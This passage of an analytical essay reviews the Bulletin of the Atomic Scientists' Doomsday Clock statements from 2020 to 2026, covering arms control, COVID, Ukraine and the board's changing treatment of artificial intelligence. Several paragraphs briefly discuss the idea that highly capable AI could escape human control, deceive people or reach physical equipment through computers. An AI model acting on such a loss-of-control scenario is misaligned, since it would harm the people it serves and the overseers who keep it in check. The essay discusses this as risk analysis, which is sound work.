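Disinformation was a secondary reason for the move. The board wrote that it was moving the hand because leaders were dismantling the means of managing the technological threats, which it judged "at least as dangerous" as in the previous two years. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had ended in 2019. The United States was suggesting that it would not extend New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and that it might leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights. Iran was enriching more uranium in response to America's withdrawal from the nuclear deal, and early in January an American drone strike had killed an Iranian general. Climate diplomacy was doing little better. The roughly 60 countries that had promised to reach net zero emissions produced only 11 per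 cent of global emissions.

It makes sense to count the loss of treaties as a danger, because inspections and regular talks give each side a better idea of what the other is doing and make a fatal misjudgement less likely. But the board went much further and declared the world more dangerous than at any time in the Cold War. It recognised that this claim needed "serious explanation", since the superpowers had once held tens of thousands more warheads. Its explanation was again the decline of treaties and institutions.

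The loss of arms control treaties cannot by itself show that 2020 was worse than 1953, when the hand first stood at two minutes, because the superpowers had no nuclear arms control treaties then. To show that 2020 was worse, the board would have needed to weigh climate change and faster weapons against the dangers of the 1950s and the enormous arsenals of the 1980s. It discussed climate change and the new hypersonic missiles, which shorten the time a country has to respond, but never made the comparison in any detail.

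A simpler explanation for the switch to seconds is that a 20-second step from two minutes left the hand at one and two-thirds minutes, which is easier to announce as 100 seconds. With the hand at two minutes, four more half-minute steps like those of 2017 and 2018 would have brought it to midnight. Neither Bronson nor the board explained why the step was 20 seconds rather than 10 or 30.

The board wanted the winner of the coming American election to reverse the country's withdrawal from the Paris agreement and make restraining Iran's nuclear programme a priority. It also asked the United States and Russia to extend New START's limits beyond 2021.

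### Artificial intelligence, a minor item

In its 2014 letter to the United Nations, the board warned of "killer robots" and described how quickly computers were becoming more powerful, but it did not mention artificial intelligence by name. In 2015 Eden and colleagues gave the subject one sentence, after mentioning Ebola and cyberattacks. They reported that advances in the field had led several prominent people to worry about human command and control over the coming decades, without saying whether they shared the worry.

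In September 2015, Mecklin told London Bubble that the board had not formally decided whether artificial intelligence was an existential threat, and that its members were split over whether the recent warnings were convincing. Pressed for his own view, he leaned slightly against the position associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* argues that machines far more capable than humans could escape human control and destroy humanity. Mecklin was not yet convinced that the threat was so large or so immediate, but he thought it needed a great deal of study. The board's division may explain why the January sentence was so cautious, since members who disagreed about the threat could still agree to report that prominent people were worried.

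For the next three years the board mostly wrote about weapons. In 2016 it listed artificial intelligence, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", alongside biotechnology and cyber threats as a possible source of global risk. The board's own text did not use the term "artificial intelligence" in 2017 or 2018, although Bronson used it in her 2017 letter. In those years the board wrote about autonomous machines, especially weapons that decide to kill without human supervision. It used stronger wording in 2017, when it warned that without good governance the risks from such machines could become existential in the coming decades.

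The board gave artificial intelligence its own paragraph in 2019. It was still particularly concerned about autonomous weapons, but it now also expected large economic and social effects and called for international cooperation to manage them. In 2020 it also warned that armed forces had begun to use artificial intelligence in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders, and that research had shown these systems could be hacked and manipulated. The board insisted that humans keep firm control of nuclear weapons.

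None of the seven statements discusses Bostrom's central concern, that a highly capable system might pursue its own goals against human interests. The board treated artificial intelligence mainly as something that armed forces might use recklessly, and by 2020 as another possible cause of nuclear war. Mecklin's doubts are consistent with this approach, but the split among the members is enough to explain it, and there is no evidence that he steered the board toward it.

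Every year from 2014 to 2018, the board formally asked for new institutions to deal with dangerous technologies. It left that request off its list in 2019 and 2020, even though its statements now gave artificial intelligence its own paragraph.

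## The statements of 2021 to 2026

Between January 2021 and January 2026, the board moved the hand three times, from 100 seconds before midnight to 85. In 2021, it worried mostly that governments were too disorganised and too dismissive of science to handle a global emergency. By 2026, it accused the leaders of the United States, Russia and China of making the dangers worse. Artificial intelligence, missing from the 2021 statement, came up in two of the board's four requests in 2026.

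### COVID-19 as a test of governments

In January 2021, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that COVID-19 had killed 1.7 million people in 2020. The board did not count the disease as an existential threat, because it would not destroy civilisation and was expected to recede. The statement's title, *This is your COVID wake-up call*, referred to the response of governments, which had ignored scientific advice, failed to cooperate and let many hundreds of thousands of people die needlessly. The board concluded that governments were just as unprepared for nuclear weapons, climate change and worse pandemics.

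The comparison works well for climate change, which also requires many governments to take scientific advice and ask people to change their habits. The board could also point to governments repeating the mistake. By the end of 2020, the G20 countries had committed about $240 billion of stimulus money to fossil fuels and $160 billion to clean energy. The comparison is weaker for nuclear war, because a nuclear crisis might last a few hours and involve a few dozen people, and a country's supply of masks is little help in predicting how they would behave.

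The pandemic gave the board the clear example of harm from lies that it had lacked in 2019. It could now cite false cures and the politics of face masks, and it wrote that in 2020 "online lying literally killed". It did not estimate how many people had died this way, but bad medical advice is much easier to connect to a death than fake news is to a nuclear decision.

The board thought the year's bad news might have justified moving the hand forward. It left the hand at 100 seconds because Joe Biden had become president a week earlier, was taking the United States back into the Paris agreement and had offered to extend New START for five years. These were mostly promises, so the board did not move the hand back. It had also given weight to Trump's words in 2017, so it was at least consistent.

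The board made sixteen requests. One was that Biden give up the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, a power that worried the board more after the attack on the US Capitol that month.

### Five weeks before the invasion

On 20 January 2022 the board again left the hand at 100 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022), headed "At doom's doorstep", described a "mixed threat environment" and found the world no safer than a year before. Russia and the United States had extended New START and begun talks on nuclear stability. But China was building missile silos on a large scale, poorer countries were still largely unvaccinated, and much of the American public believed that Biden had lost the election. Most of the statement's thirteen requests repeated those of 2021.

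The board mentioned Ukraine in one sentence, calling it a potential flashpoint and noting the Russian troops at its border. It paid more attention to the Nuclear Posture Review, in which the American government was about to set out its nuclear policy, and announced that the review would influence the next setting of the Clock. This was an unusual hint about a future decision. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and when the next setting came, the Bulletin's press release did not mention the review.

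The board does not claim to make forecasts, and the 2022 setting shows the risk of treating the Clock as a warning. The board did not move the hand while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, and moved it only when the war was eleven months old.

### Ukraine and the move to 90 seconds

The 2023 move is the easiest of the three to explain. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributed it "largely but not exclusively" to the invasion and the increased risk of nuclear escalation in its press release of 24 January, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023). The board wrote in *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023) that Russia had made thinly veiled nuclear threats and that the war could escalate "by accident, intention, or miscalculation".

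The Bulletin also published the statement in Ukrainian and Russian. The Russian text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023), gives the board's wider argument. Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and had broken that promise. Russian forces had fought around the nuclear plants at Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia. European countries that wanted to stop buying Russian gas were investing in gas from elsewhere when such investment needed to shrink. Because Russia had spread false stories about Ukrainian biological weapons, the board feared that Russia might be thinking of using its own.

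Speaking to Salon in June 2026, Mecklin rejected the argument that the broken promise showed Ukraine should have kept the weapons. They had belonged to the Soviet Union and Moscow controlled them, and he thought trying to build a Ukrainian arsenal would only have made Russia invade sooner. He also said that Russia had apparently considered using one or two nuclear weapons when parts of its front looked close to collapse. If so, the board was right to take the threats seriously.

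In the main text, the board replaced the long lists of requests from 2021 and 2022 with a few about the war. It saw no clear path to a just peace, but it wanted the United States to stay open to talks with Moscow and suggested regular contact between senior American and Russian officers. The advice was modest for a year of "unprecedented danger", but probably realistic.

### A hold and a single second

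A year later the war continued and the hand stayed at 90 seconds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told readers not to take this as a sign that international security had improved, and asked leaders to respond as if it were the most dangerous moment in modern history, because it might be. In the press release by Starkey (2024), Bronson also said the unchanged time did not mean the world was stable. The board had given much the same warning in 2016 and 2022.

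The reasons for moving the Clock one second in January 2025 are harder to distinguish from reasons for leaving it unchanged again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that worrying trends had continued and that leaders had failed to change course. In the nuclear section, the board acknowledged "no calamitous new developments" during 2024 but added that this was hardly good news. Russia had lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons, China's arsenal had grown to about 600 warheads, and Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly. The average air temperature from January to September had been 1.54 degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level. The board also worried about bird flu, which had spread to dairy products and infected some people.

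The one piece of possible good news in the 2025 statement was that China had twice proposed that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The other four did not respond. In 2021 and 2022 the board had asked the United States to adopt such a policy, but in 2025 it reported China's offer without asking anyone to accept it.

That year, the board's main request was that the United States, China and Russia begin serious discussions about all the dangers. It held these three countries chiefly responsible because together they have the power to destroy civilisation. It also wrote that the United States could "no longer be counted on" as a voice of nuclear moderation, partly because the board expected the new Trump administration to build weapons faster.

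### "Failure of leadership"

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement of 27 January 2026 is the only one of the six whose title gives just the time. The board blamed the four-second move on a "failure of leadership". Major powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic, it wrote, and their "winner-takes-all" competition was destroying the cooperation needed to reduce every danger on its list. Elbegdorj Tsakhia, a former president of Mongolia, had already used the phrase "failure of leadership" in the Bulletin's 2023 press release to describe what the world's crises had in common.

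The board had plenty of evidence of nuclear danger. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June. New START was about to expire. The American government was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in space, which the board expected to provoke Russia and China into building more weapons.

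The board also raised a new biological danger, "mirror life", meaning cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024 scientists from nine countries had warned against creating such cells because they might escape the normal limits on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. Nobody has made one yet, and the board asked governments to act before anyone does.

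The board called the rise of autocracy a "threat accelerant", a term similar to the "threat multiplier" of earlier years. It did not consider autocracy an existential threat in itself, but argued that leaders who see every dispute as us against them cooperate less and answer to fewer people, which makes the other dangers harder to reverse.

The board's detailed criticism was uneven. It criticised Trump's policies on energy, public health and artificial intelligence, and asked Congress to reject his "war on renewable energy", but did not mention China, the world's largest emitter, in its summary of climate change. The imbalance is awkward in a statement about the failures of all the major powers, though an American magazine will naturally know more about Washington and hope for more influence there.

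Some of the nuclear warnings soon looked too mild. By June 2026, as Mecklin told Salon, no treaty limited the American and Russian arsenals any longer, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

### Artificial intelligence since 2023

The board did not mention artificial intelligence in 2021. In 2022 it mentioned it only as a surveillance tool in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities had tested systems meant to read emotions in Uyghurs' faces. The January 2023 press release left artificial intelligence out of its list of technological dangers, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier.

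That had changed by January 2024. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the advance of generative artificial intelligence, which produces text and images, the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. The table compares this statement with the next two.

| | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
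| Existential threat in itself | Experts disagree | "Highly speculative", though dangers will grow with newer models | Listed among "apocalyptic dangers", without discussion |
| False information | Could speed up the corruption of public debate | Makes falsehoods easier to spread and harder to detect | Could "supercharge" disinformation campaigns |
| Military use | American plans for thousands of autonomous weapons | Targeting in Ukraine and Gaza; Russian plans for nuclear command | Too much reliance on opaque systems in nuclear decisions |
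| Biology | Biotechnology named as a field that may need rules | Could help design weapons with no countermeasures | Could help design pathogens with no effective defences |
| Remedies | Agree on which uses to govern, then on the rules | The same | Talks on military use; cooperation against biological threats |

The board's position on whether artificial intelligence could itself end civilisation shifted between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it reported that some respected experts feared this, while others found the idea "highly speculative" and a distraction from present harms. In 2025 the board itself called the idea "highly speculative". In 2026 it dropped the phrase without explaining whether it had changed its mind.

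The board's main argument for doubt was that software cannot physically hurt anyone without a link to something in the physical world. It wrote in 2024 that if someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the existential threat to humanity would come from the nuclear weapons, not from ChatGPT. The following year it added that the link could also run through "decisions that humans make". This was a large concession, because a system that can advise or deceive people meets the wider condition, and one that can operate a computer may be able to reach equipment that computers control. The board itself described a robot-run laboratory that used the output of language models to make new materials.

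The argument shows that a dangerous system would need some way to act, which people who share Bostrom's fear of losing control do not usually deny. As in its earlier statements, the board did not address that fear directly. It saw the danger as people making bad decisions about where to use the technology.

The evidence is strongest for military use of artificial intelligence. In 2025 the board cited several reports of its use in Ukrainian targeting systems, an Israeli system that reportedly drew up lists of targets in Gaza, and public statements about Russia's plans for its nuclear command system. The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that artificial intelligence might help inform it. A commander with minutes to decide, however, has little chance to check a machine's conclusion. In the technology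 section of the 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists answered that having a human in the loop is not enough if that person depends too heavily on an opaque system.

The biological claim is potentially more serious, but the board supported it with less evidence. In 2025 it wrote that advances in artificial intelligence had already increased the risk that terrorists or states could design new weapons, but a year later it wrote in its technology section only that "some researchers are concerned". It described no experiment or attempted attack. The board was more concrete about false information in 2026, when it cited AI-generated videos that Trump had shared about the "medbed", a supposed miracle treatment from a conspiracy theory.

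The remedies became more specific over the three years. In 2024 and 2025 the board welcomed early steps such as the European Union's AI Act and Biden's executive order on AI safety, although Trump had revoked the order eight days before the 2025 statement came out. In 2026 the board criticised the revocation and asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for using AI in their armed forces, especially in nuclear command. It also called for international cooperation to prevent the use of AI to create biological threats.

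Those two requests concern the dangers that the board could most easily describe with the word "catastrophe". It made no request about disinformation, though it called the governance of artificial intelligence and social media "essential". It also asked nothing of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and did not call for a replacement for Biden's order.

### Mecklin's interest in the subject

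Mecklin had been following artificial intelligence for much longer than the statements suggest. He told Benedict in December 2025 that around 2006 he used to attend evening talks at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, Florida, near where he lived, and that they convinced him the technology would be "a major deal". Benedict remembered it as one of the first things Mecklin talked about when he joined the Bulletin. The magazine then covered nuclear weapons, climate change and biosecurity. When biosecurity later became "disruptive technologies", Mecklin saw a chance to cover artificial intelligence.

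This fits with his doubts in 2015, since he could find the subject important without believing it threatened human survival. In the 2025 conversation, he said the magazine's early articles on the ethics of artificial intelligence had made it a place for people worried about a superintelligence that might "turn us all into pets or kill us all". He did not say whether he now shared that worry.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from artificial intelligence, has funded a year-long Bulletin project on the subject, including investigative reporting. Mecklin called the funding significant but did not name the sum. The Clock statement that followed seven weeks later shows no sign of the institute's influence, though a funder with such strong views could affect a magazine's choice of stories. The board did not take up the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence,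 for which the institute is best known.

In January 2026 the board asked only for talks about military uses of artificial intelligence. In June Mecklin went further, telling Salon that the United States and China were "very stupidly" in an arms race over the technology and that smart leaders would negotiate a way out of it. He considered the whole race expensive and unproductive as well as dangerous, but he did not suggest what an agreement should contain.

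### The handover

Mecklin told Salon in the same interview that he would step down as editor in "a couple months", after 15 years at the Bulletin. The Bulletin has since announced that its new editor in chief is Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who has written a history of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The Bulletin also announced that Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin were joining the Science and Security Board. Lewis specializes in nuclear proliferation and is known for studying missile sites in satellite photographs. Lin, the cyber policy scholar, was on the board in 2024 and 2025, so he has presumably returned after a break.

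The next setting is due in January 2027. The Bulletin made each of its last four announcements on the fourth Tuesday of January, which in 2027 is the 26th. Unlike Mecklin before his first announcement, Weinberger has probably had time to take part in the board's autumn discussions.
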